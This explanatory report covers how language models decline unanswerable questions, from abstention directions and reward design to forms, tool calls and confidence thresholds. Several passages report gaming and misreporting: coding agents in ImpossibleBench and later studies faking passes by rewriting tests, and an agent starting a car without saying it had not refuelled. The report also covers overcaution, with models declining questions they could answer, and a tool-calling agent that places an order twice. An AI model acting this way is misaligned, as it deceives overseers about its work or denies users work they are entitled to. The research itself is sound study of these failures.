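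### Familiar names and abstention directions

Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default and that a familiar name switches this default off. This finding concerns missing knowledge. Itai and colleagues, summarizing that work, add that hallucinations follow when this mechanism fails, and that Anthropic could induce both refusals and hallucinations by intervening on it. The mechanism might fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact in question.

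Haiku's default is the reverse of the pattern in the small models, where the push to answer comes first and the correction comes late. The two studies used different models and different kinds of question, so both can be right, but neither describes how language models decline in general.

Itai and colleagues tested whether they could increase or decrease a model's abstention without tracing a circuit. They wrote pairs of questions that differed in one phrase, such as "the film *Casino Royale*" and "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*". They averaged the model's activations over 64 ambiguous questions and over their 64 clear counterparts, then subtracted one average from the other. The result was an "abstention direction" that they could add to or subtract from the activations while the model was writing. They computed separate directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harmful requests.

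When the open model Qwen3-4B was asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, it confidently answered 1940. After the ambiguity direction was added to its middle layers, it asked which bill the user meant. But adding a direction also made the model decline more of the questions it should have answered, so strengthening the signal does not make it more accurate.

The directions also overlap. When the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model stopped reporting that it had no information about a fictional film character and invented an actress who played her. The cosine similarity between the directions for harm and missing knowledge was 0.19, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The overlap is modest, but two random directions in 2,560 dimensions would typically score about 0.02. A developer who weakens safety refusals could therefore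 increase fabrication by accident. The evidence comes from just two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters.

### Noticing the flaw and carrying on

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which makes it easier to see when they notice that a question is unanswerable but don't decline. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five of these models maths problems with a flaw, such as a missing number or an undefined operation. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. Depending on the model, they did so on 17% to 54% of the unsolvable test problems.

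Some failures involved invented details, such as a $9.99 handling charge that one model added to a problem about how much a shopper would save on an appliance. In other cases, the model wrote that it had no definition of an operation but kept returning to the problem until it reached the 10,000-token limit.

The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and demanded an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that had run to the limit, the model could give a correct "I don't know" when interrupted. When asked why the question had no answer, the models often explained the flaw correctly. Because that prompt reveals that there is a flaw, this result shows that the models could find one, not that they already suspected it. In their other test, which avoids this problem, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' activations. By the end of the reasoning, most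 of these classifiers could tell solvable from unsolvable problems more than 80% of the time.

Liu and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to monitor the reasoning and steer the model towards declining when it detected a flaw. One 8-billion-parameter model increased the share of unsolvable problems it declined from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell from 62.0% to 60.9%. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, went from declining 54.2% of unsolvable problems to declining 78.2%, and lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Such small losses suggest that the models were already capable of declining many of the unsolvable problems they had tried to answer.

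### How each stage of post-training changes declining

The broadest evidence on training is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025. It combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The team tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which are now old. They mainly measured abstention recall, the share of questions a model should decline that it did decline. Model size made almost no difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar averages.

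To separate the effects of training stages, the team used Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example requests with good replies | Better on most kinds of question, but a sharp drop when context is missing |
| Preference training | Pairs of replies, one preferred over the other | Better on most kinds of question |
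| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | A reward when a program verifies the result | Worse |

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the drop in abstention on requests with missing context may reflect a lack of such requests in the training examples. If nearly every example request comes with a full reply, the model learns to give full replies.

The last stage resembles the training behind reasoning models, so the team compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average after reasoning training. It fell even in maths and science, the subjects this training improves most. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but left abstention flat or made it worse, although results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubts in their written reasoning but left them out of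 the final answer.

Newer open models show a similar gap. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, using a prompt warning that information might be missing. The reasoning versions were better at answering answerable questions than at abstaining on unanswerable ones, and this gap was larger than in the ordinary versions. They also wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, even though they usually noted within about the first quarter of the text that information was missing.

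### How models from 2026 behave

Abstention recall for more recent models varies a great deal with the kind of question. The table gives May 2026 results for three models that newer versions have since replaced, taken from Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* and the benchmark site's pages for UMWP, QAQA and BB Known Unk.

| Type of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
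|---|---|---|---|
| No known answer | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| Maths problems made unanswerable | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
| Questionable assumptions | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Answers that have changed | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |

The percentages are consistent with sets of 23, 53, 27 and 56 questions, so small differences mean little. The last row is also harder to interpret because Kirichenko and colleagues originally counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since their models' training data ended, and a newer model may have learned the new answer.

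How often a model guesses also depends on its developer. When GPT-5.5 was released, it had the highest accuracy on the factual test AA-Omniscience, 57%, The Decoder reported. But it gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model abstains because the right answer is missing. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* with 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each of which offered "I abstain from answering" as an option. One version of the questions included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. The table below covers six of the eight models, and its last column is an estimate reconstructed from the published averages.

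| Model | Declined, right answer listed | Declined, right answer removed | Accuracy when answering, right answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | about 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | about 52% |

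Across all eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable. Terra picked the right answer about half the time when it was available, but chose a wrong option on nearly every question once it was removed.

Wilcox and colleagues count an abstention as false whenever the right answer was listed, even if the model did not know it. Astra's 63% therefore overstates how often it declined a question it could have answered correctly. Still, out of every 100 questions, Astra gave about 34 right answers and 3 wrong ones, while 5.6 Sol gave about 58 right and 42 wrong. If Astra could have matched Sol by answering everything, it gave up about 24 right answers to avoid 39 wrong ones. Language models wrote and validated the questions, and no expert checked them, so some of the answers scored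 as right may be wrong.

Models do better when the evidence is plainly absent. In an experiment described in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" to data-analysis tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never chose this option when it had the data, and chose it in 59% of runs after the researchers withdrew the data. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of AI agents on satellite images, twelve questions lacked the evidence for an answer. Ten models declined them in at least 30 of 36 runs, although Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 5.

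Some of the models in *EarthRecord* had the opposite problem and declined too often. GPT-6 Astra declined 38.8% of runs on questions that asked it to recognise something in an image, usually after two or three steps and without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Astra's caution did make its answers more reliable, and it was right in 98% of the runs where it answered questions that needed a map.

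### Rewards for declining, and how they collapse

If rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, the obvious fix is to change the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a question and a program scores each one. Training then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. A developer can score a correct answer 1, declining 0 and a wrong answer −L, which favours answering only when the model's chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L).

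This can go badly wrong with a weak model. Suppose that a model is right 20% of the time and L is 1. Answering earns an average of

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6,

while declining earns 0. Now suppose that in ten attempts at a question the model declines five times, answers correctly once and answers wrongly four times. The average reward is −0.3. The correct answer beats that by 1.3, each abstention beats it by 0.3, and each wrong answer falls short by 0.7. Taken together, the abstentions are 1.5 above the average and the answers 1.5 below it. If the model can't yet tell its good answers from its bad ones, it learns to decline everything.

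Declining may be the best choice for a model that is right only 20% of the time, but training is supposed to raise that figure. If that model declines 99% of the time, only about 3% of groups of 16 attempts contain a correct answer. When every attempt in a group is an abstention, the rewards are all equal, so no attempt scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general form of this result in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. As the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, the training signal shrinks at least in proportion to the combined probability of the others. Their reward is 1 for success, c for declining (or another safe fallback) and 0 for an error, which is the same scheme on a different scale, with c = L/(1 + L).

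They first tested it in a maze where a small neural network could either look for the goal or retreat to a safe square nearby. With c at 0.3 or more, the network soon learned under standard training to always retreat. At 0.1 it learned to almost never retreat, and at 0.2 its progress stalled. A 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained on maths with c = 0.4 also learned to decline every training problem.

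One way to adjust the reward is to account for how hard each question is. *TIAR* (2026) uses rewards of 1, 0 and −1, then adds λ(1 − 2p) to the reward for each abstention, where p is the share of the model's answers to that question that were right and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment is +0.6λ at p = 0.2 and −0.6λ at p = 0.8. This teaches the model to treat hard and easy questions differently. But a model that is right 20% of the time on every question would get a bonus for declining them all, and the adjustment has no effect once the model has stopped answering.

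### Keeping the incentive to solve problems

Arora and colleagues' own method, GracefulRL, changes what training maximises. Instead of the average reward, it maximises

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Each success therefore counts more as success becomes rarer, so the incentive to solve the problem persists. The second term rewards the model for avoiding errors, whether by succeeding or by declining.

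Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question, with 1 success, 13 abstentions and 2 errors, and c is 0.4. Under the ordinary reward, the average is 6.2/16, or about 0.39. Each abstention gets 0.40, just above the average, so declining becomes even more likely. GracefulRL instead divides 0.6 among the successes and 0.4 among all attempts that were not errors. The success gets about 0.63 and each abstention about 0.03, which is below the new average of about 0.06, so declining becomes less likely. If no attempt had succeeded, only the 0.4 would be distributed and abstentions would get more than errors. The model would then learn to decline the question without anyone having to label it as too hard in advance.

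The team trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on maths problems. Each problem included a phrase that set the level of caution, ranging from an instruction to always attempt an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter model made errors on 79.1% of problems at the boldest setting and 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by 3.1 points.

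Arora and colleagues measure success, fallback and error, so the fall in success is the best estimate of false abstention. By that measure, the cautious setting avoided about 23 errors for each correct answer it lost. This loss looks small partly because the model could solve few of these problems. If the boldest setting never declined, its success rate was about 21%, and the cautious setting lost roughly one in seven of those successes.

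Caution also carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score rose from 0.472 at a bold setting to 0.677 at the most cautious one. This score penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions. A standard instruction-following model of the same size scored 0.590. The phrases changed behaviour in the intended direction, unlike the stated thresholds that Moon tried on models without this training.

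A safe fallback does not always reduce successes. In the game Minesweeper, Arora and colleagues counted clearing the board as a success, hitting a mine as an error, and stopping early without hitting one as a fallback. Compared with training that rewarded success alone, training with c = 0.5 raised success from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. The researchers suggest that safer moves left the model in positions where it was easier to finish. They did not test coding agents or other long tasks.

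### Rewarding a model for stopping

Tsvilodub and colleagues studied the text that reasoning models write after noticing that something is missing, and compared the models with data from 83 human participants. The participants spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and identified the unanswerable ones more often than chance.

The team's reward combines the outcome with the share of the reasoning that comes after the discovery:

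reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

"Correct" is 1 if the model answers an answerable question correctly or declines an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to identify missing information. If the model identifies the gap in sentence 10 and declines after 40 sentences, the reward is 1 − 0.5 × 30/40, or 0.625. If it declines after 12 sentences, the reward is about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by identifying the gap later, but the researchers checked for this and found that the model mostly learned to stop sooner.

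Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters were trained on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Abstention recall rose by 17.5 points on average (the abstract gives 14.7%), and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, which includes any new false abstentions. A simple length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points.

A reward for correctness alone, with no penalty for extra reasoning, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from including unanswerable questions in training and counting "I don't know" as the correct response. Someone has to label the questions first, a step GracefulRL avoids. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of request.

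## Giving the system an explicit way to decline

Training can make a model more likely to decline, but a model can decline only if the software around it accepts that as an output. Many designs accept only a definite answer. A multiple-choice question may not include "none of these", and a form may have a required field. Software may force the model to call a tool (an outside function, such as a weather lookup), or it may count a task as finished only when an automatic check passes. Each of these designs has a corresponding fix that lets the model decline.

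| Format | What the model cannot do | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Reject every option | Add "none of these" and "insufficient evidence" |
| Required field in a form | Leave the field empty | Allow an empty value, with a code for the reason |
| Compulsory tool call | Reply without calling the tool | Make the call optional, or add a "cannot complete" tool |
| Task that counts only when completed | Stop early | Add a "cannot complete" action that counts as a proper outcome |

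Multiple-choice questions need both "none of these" and "insufficient evidence" as options, because the first is a definite answer that requires some knowledge and the second is an abstention.

### A date in a field that cannot be empty

Business software often needs a model's reply as data rather than prose, commonly in JSON, a format made up of named fields and their values. A schema sets out the fields and what each may contain. Developers can ask the model to follow the schema, or they can enforce it through constrained decoding. With constrained decoding, before the model picks each token, the software removes every token that would break the schema and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

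Suppose the company in the parental-leave example wants a table of its leave rules, with a field for the date by which staff must use carried-over leave. No document gives one. The model gives a probability of 70% to "null", JSON's word for an empty value, and 2% to 31 March. It spreads the other 28% over other dates, each less likely than 31 March. If the schema allows null, null will usually win. If the schema requires a date, the software removes null and divides the other probabilities by what is left:

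0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.067.

The probability of 31 March rises to about 6.7%. Software that always takes the likeliest value now prints 31 March. Software that samples prints a different date 93% of the time, with even less support. Either way, the date looks just like the ones the model copied from the handbook. Anyone who reads the model's confidence off the rescaled probabilities will also find it more than three times too high. (A date takes several tokens and the software rescales at each one, so real figures would differ a little.)

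OpenAI's guide to this feature, *Structured Outputs*, promises that the model will not omit a required field. Its sample schema for calendar events requires a name, a date and a list of participants, and doesn't allow null for any of them. The guide also describes a refusal signal that software can detect, but this signal marks safety refusals, not missing information. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *API rejects valid JSON schema*, says that all fields must be required, but that developers can imitate an optional field by allowing null alongside its normal type. With that small change, the model can return null when a message contains no date.

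A null alone does not show why the system gave no answer. The handbook may not state the date, the search may have missed the right page, or two pages may give different dates. A second field can hold a short code for the reason, so staff know whether to write a rule, upload a document or resolve a contradiction.

Two benchmarks for extracting data from documents, both called ExtractBench, handle empty values differently. The February *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguishes a field the model marked as null from one it left out. It also separates omissions, where the model misses a value the document contains, from hallucinations, where it supplies a value the document lacks. The July *ExtractBench* (2026) treats null and left-out fields alike. When the document has no value, it credits either and counts an invented value as an error.

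That removes the reward for filling fields that should be blank, but some reward for guessing remains. When the document contains a value, the July benchmark scores null the same as a wrong answer. If a model assigns a 10% probability to a field being blank and a 15% probability to its best date being right, giving the date has the higher expected score, even though the date is probably wrong.

Some formats require a filler value. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests data extraction from images, includes prompt instructions for filling required fields when a model can't extract a value. Unless the schema sets its own default, a text field gets "#" and a field with a fixed list of choices gets the first choice. People can recognise "#" as a placeholder, but if the choices are "approved", "rejected" and "pending", a missing decision is recorded as "approved".

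### The same form with and without an empty value

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) is the most direct test of this fix. It gave thirteen models 40 social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked them to describe how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a JSON form where every field accepted null or "insufficient evidence", and in a JSON form where every field was required and accepted neither. Any concrete description was a fabrication, because the models had no replies to describe. The table shows how often they fabricated.

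| Model | Prose | Form with an empty value | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other small open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The two forms use the same post, question and JSON format, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of letting a model leave a field empty. GPT-5.5 is the clearest case, as it fabricated every time it had to fill in a field and never when it could leave one empty.

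Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. This fits GPT-5.5 much better than the small open models, most of which also fabricated nearly every time when answering in prose. Allowing an empty value can't help much if the model would not have declined anyway.

Haiku's figure in the last column is 0% because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials and wrote a prose explanation instead. Opus did the same in 39 of 53. These responses are honest, but software that expects JSON will treat them as a crash. When the form allowed an empty value, Haiku fabricated an answer in 58% of trials. Adding that option made its answers less honest, perhaps because it no longer had a reason to reject the whole form.

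In these trials the models could break the schema, as Haiku did. Usman therefore also ran five small open models under constrained decoding, with "insufficient evidence" or null always permitted. In 203 trials, no model used either in the three fields that described the reaction (overall sentiment, main themes and a representative comment). The models used "insufficient evidence" 12 times in a fourth field, level of controversy. Usman infers that the models recognized the option but avoided it where using it would have meant giving up an answer. This may read too much into the pattern, because all 12 uses came from two models and controversy may be harder to make up than sentiment.

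The type of field also matters. In a second test, the models filled in forms about 20 support tickets whose phone calls had no transcripts. When the form didn't allow an empty value, GPT-5.5 picked a customer mood from a fixed list in all 20 cases. But it never invented a quotation, because that field took free text and the model could write "no quote available". Developers who can't repair every field at once should probably start with those that use fixed lists.

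The three Claude models fabricated nothing about the customers in any format. When given the form without an empty value, Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. Without being asked to, it had roughly reproduced the null value with a reason code. When the tickets did include a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every required field correctly.

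Telling a model not to guess is a poor substitute for letting it return an empty value. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction had no effect on four of the six models Usman tried, though each had only ten trials. A company that switches an assistant from prose to required fields could lose this safeguard without noticing.

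### Options that models ignore or overuse

The Arctic science test by Wilcox and colleagues always offered "I abstain from answering", so it can't show the effect of adding that option. It does show that the option may give little protection. When a wrong option replaced the right answer, ChatGPT Astra's errors rose from about 3 to about 26 in every 100 questions. On balance, only about a third of the questions it had been getting right turned into abstentions, and it chose a false answer for the rest.

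Part of the reason may be the option's wording. "I abstain from answering" is an odd way to report a definite judgment that all four answers are false. Models that made this judgment might have chosen "None of these" more often, but Wilcox and colleagues tested only one option with one prompt.

*EarthRecord* also has no version without the option, since every answer field accepts "insufficient evidence". Most of the models tested used this value when they should have, but Kimi K2.5 did so in only 20 of 36 runs.

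GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, like GPT-6 Astra, tended to decline too often, and how often all three declined depended on the kind of question. One group of 41 questions asked what had happened on the ground, such as whether a forest had burned, and the agent had to map the change from satellite images. The three models declined in 46% to 67% of their runs on these questions. Another 37 questions also required a map but asked for something calculable, such as the trend in a lake's area. The models declined in only 0.9% to 2.7% of those runs, so the need to make a map can't be the whole explanation. They weren't bad at the first group either, since at least 85% of the answers they did give were right.

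Astra even did slightly worse with the satellite data than without it on questions about what was on the ground. It got 54.8% of them right in all three attempts with the data and 58.9% when it had to answer from general knowledge. These models mostly declined without opening an image, so software could reject "insufficient evidence" until the agent has opened at least one. The software could also check the evidence itself before releasing any answer, but *EarthRecord* tested neither approach.

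### Compulsory tool calls

Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers, lists four settings for tool calls. "Auto" lets Claude decide whether to call a tool, "any" requires it to call one of the available tools, "tool" requires it to call a particular one, and "none" prevents it from calling any. Under "any" and "tool", the software starts the model's reply with the tool call, so the model can't first explain that something is missing, even if the developer has asked for explanations.

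If a user asks about the weather without naming a place, and the weather tool requires a location, a model forced to call the tool has to supply one. The guide warns that Anthropic's small Haiku models may infer such missing details.

With "auto", the model can reply with a question about the location. A developer who needs every reply to be a tool call can keep "any" and add a tool called "cannot complete", with a field for the reason. With "tool", the developer has to build the option to decline into the chosen tool by letting the location be null. Anthropic doesn't support compulsory calls on Claude Mythos Preview, or on other models when they reason before answering, so the problem doesn't arise in those cases.

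Instructions and settings can conflict, as with one prompt in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of agents with unreliable tools. The prompt forbids the model to invent missing arguments (the details a tool needs), but the software forces it to call one particular tool. If a required argument is missing, the model can't make a complete call without breaking the instruction. As a fallback, it may return a plain JSON object, but only with the fields the schema permits, so it can't report what is missing unless the schema has a field for that.

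Making calls optional doesn't guarantee that a model will decline when it should. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes tests in which the researchers withheld the tool that a request needed. In one, a user wanted to buy shares. The model xLAM-2-8b looked up the account and the share price, then called the missing order tool anyway, with every detail filled in correctly. When the test restored the tool a turn later, the model placed the order again and created a duplicate. Of 78 failures of this kind that the researchers checked, 92.3% involved a call to the missing tool. (This is a share of failures, so it doesn't give the rate at which the model fails.)

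Qwen3-8B failed less visibly. When a user asked it to fill up a car but gave no amount, it sensibly asked how many litres. But when the refuelling tool was missing and the user wanted the car refuelled and started, it started the engine without mentioning that it hadn't refuelled the car. A "cannot complete" tool would give this model something specific to call, but the study didn't include one. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), which tests models with no tools or only irrelevant ones, reports that strengthening a model's reasoning makes it hallucinate tools more.

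### Tasks that count only when completed

Coding agents work on a program until its tests pass. If a test is faulty, the honest response is to stop and report it, but this counts as failure when passing the tests is the only accepted outcome. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates this situation by taking tasks based on real software repairs and adding tests that contradict one another or the written specification. No correct program can pass these tests, so an agent that passes has faked the result, for instance by rewriting the tests or by making the program detect them.

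The instructions already told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. However, the set-up kept them working for a fixed number of turns and sent back the failed tests after each attempt. In a second version, an agent could end its run at once by submitting the phrase "flag_for_human_intervention". Faked passes fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The option reduced performance relatively little on the original, solvable tasks.

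This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the option, because the second version also added an instruction about when to use it and reduced repeated attempts after failure. The retries probably account for only a small part of the change. In a separate comparison across all the models, allowing repeated attempts raised faked passes from 33% to 38%, while GPT-5's rate fell by 45 points when it could flag the task. The study can't separate the effect of the option from that of the instruction. An agent is unlikely to use an option it hasn't been told about, but the instruction to look for errors might have reduced faking by itself.

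*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, October 2026), a successor to that study, produced a larger effect without adding any new action. Ozer and Nti gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. The agents could already write a report at the end, and they were told that a task was accepted when all tests passed. Five of the models faked a pass in 88% of runs. Ozer and Nti then added a short instruction to follow the specification, leave the faulty test failing and explain the conflict, which they described as "an acceptable outcome". No model faked a pass in the 280 runs with this instruction, and the agent reported the conflict in 279 of them.

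The agents had been able to report the conflict all along, but the new instruction let a report count as a proper result. It also established which requirement came first, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found the reverse effect in agents that could always report the faulty test and were always forbidden to fake a pass. When the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone faked a pass. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did, but these agents had been told that they belonged to a team, so the two groups don't match perfectly. A "cannot complete" button is therefore not enough by itself. The system also has to accept that outcome, for example by closing the task as "blocked" and sending it to a person rather than returning it to the agent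 as a failure.

### How wording changes the use of an option

Even a well-designed form depends on the text around it. De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, used recordings of people reading neutral sentences, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks", while holding one hand in cold or warm water. Seven models had to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10 based on transcripts. A simple classifier could detect some pain from the sound of the voices (AUROC 0.62) but did no better than chance from the words (0.49), so any score a model gave based on the transcripts was a guess.

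Every prompt used the same JSON form, with null as a permitted score, a flag for abstaining and a field for the model's confidence, so the option to abstain stayed fixed while the wording varied. With neutral prompts, six of the seven models declined at least 97% of the time. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, declined 91% of the time when the prompt described abstaining as "fully acceptable and often correct" and explained when to do it, but only 58% when the prompt left this out.

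De and Pavuluri then put the models under pressure. In one set of prompts, a doctor needed a rating at once, and in one of the three wordings, abstaining was "not an option in this workflow". The researchers tried each wording on 51 transcripts and counted a score as confident if the model reported confidence of 0.7 or more.

| Model | Declined under pressure: average (range over three wordings) | Gave a confident score |
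|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% (92–100%) | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% (90–100%) | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% (29–100%) | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% (14–92%) | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% (18–100%) | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% (29–45%) | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% (0–45%) | 76% |

A test that used only one wording could have shown GPT-5.2 declining almost always or hardly ever, depending on the wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash had looked as careful as the best models under neutral prompts, yet it gave a confident score in more than half of these trials. One transcript read "10 inches" and received a pain score of 10 with a confidence of 1.0. The type of pressure mattered too. When a user suggested that the speaker's pain was about 8 out of 10, GPT-4o mini gave a confident score 42% of the time, but Gemini did so only 10% of the time.

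When GPT-5.2 gave in and gave a score, it reported low confidence, 0.27 on average. In a related test with forced scores, its rating was always 1. This is a sensible guess, since 47% of the recordings were rated 1, more than any other rating. But if hospital software stores the score and discards the confidence, a patient in severe pain is recorded at the bottom of the scale.

These are older models, and an instruction that forbids abstaining makes the test harsh, because a model that answers is partly doing as it was told. But similar conflicts can easily arise in products when one team writes the standing instructions and another designs the form. In Usman's experiment, models usually guessed when the form had no empty value, even if they were told not to. Here, models told to answer often did so even though the form allowed them to abstain. Developers who add a null value should therefore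 also search the rest of the prompt for sentences such as "always provide a rating", and test the revised prompt with several wordings.

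## Measuring confidence and setting a threshold

If a change of wording can determine whether a model declines, a developer may prefer to leave that decision to separate software. In this approach, which researchers call selective prediction, the model drafts an answer and the software withholds any answer whose confidence score falls below a threshold. The hard parts are finding a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones and choosing the threshold.

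### Chow's reject rule

In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at Burroughs, studied how a machine should read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Poor printing and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of reading it, and assigned a loss to every outcome. He extended the analysis in 1970. Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

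Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct reading, 1 for a misreading and c for a rejection. If the likeliest reading has a probability p of being right, the average penalty for accepting it is 1 − p. The machine should therefore accept when 1 − p is less than c, or equivalently when p is above 1 − c. This is the L/(1 + L) threshold on a different scale. If c is 0.2, the machine accepts when p is above 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it doesn't need to distinguish a p of 0.88 from a p of 0.96, because both are above the threshold.

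A character exactly at that threshold would be read correctly four times out of five, so even a perfect version of the rule rejects many correct readings. Chow showed that as errors become rarer, avoiding each further error means rejecting more correct readings. He also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, which was useful because the machine could count its rejections, but a person had to find its errors.

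These results assume that the machine's probabilities are correct, but a language model's probabilities usually aren't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are incorrect.

### The risk-coverage curve

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named the trade between answering more and erring less the "risk-coverage trade-off". *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes how to compute the risk-coverage curve by sorting the answers from most to least confident and calculating coverage and selective risk after each one. The example below uses ten invented answers.

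| Confidence | Answer | Coverage if the system stops here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.93 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.86 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.81 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.72 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.64 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.55 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

A threshold of 0.92 lets through three answers, all correct. At 0.80 the system gives six answers and one is wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 17%. At 0.50 it gives nine answers and two are wrong, so coverage is 90% and risk is 22%. Plotted against coverage, risk stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25%, falls to 14% at 70% coverage, and ends at 30% at full coverage, which is the error rate of a system that never abstains. Lowering the threshold therefore sometimes reduces risk as well as increasing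 coverage, which will matter when choosing a threshold.

The average of the ten risks is about 15%. It would have been 6% if all the right answers had come first, and a random order would average 30%, so these scores rank the answers fairly well. They are also slightly too high, since they add up to 7.7 and only seven answers were right. Ranking is separate from calibration, since squaring every score would change the calibration but not the order, and hence not the curve.

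### Token probabilities

One way to score confidence is to multiply or average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. This takes less computation than any other confidence score, almost none, because the model has already computed the probabilities. However, many companies don't give customers access to them.

An answer's probability depends on its wording as well as its content. If a fact can be put in five ways, each gets only part of the probability, and multiplying token probabilities penalises long answers. The relationship between probability and correctness can also reverse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the open model Qwen3 with its written reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else the same. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a high answer probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off but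 a wrong one with reasoning on. A threshold tuned in one mode would therefore have kept the wrong answers in the other.

### Confidence that the model states

A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens to the reply.

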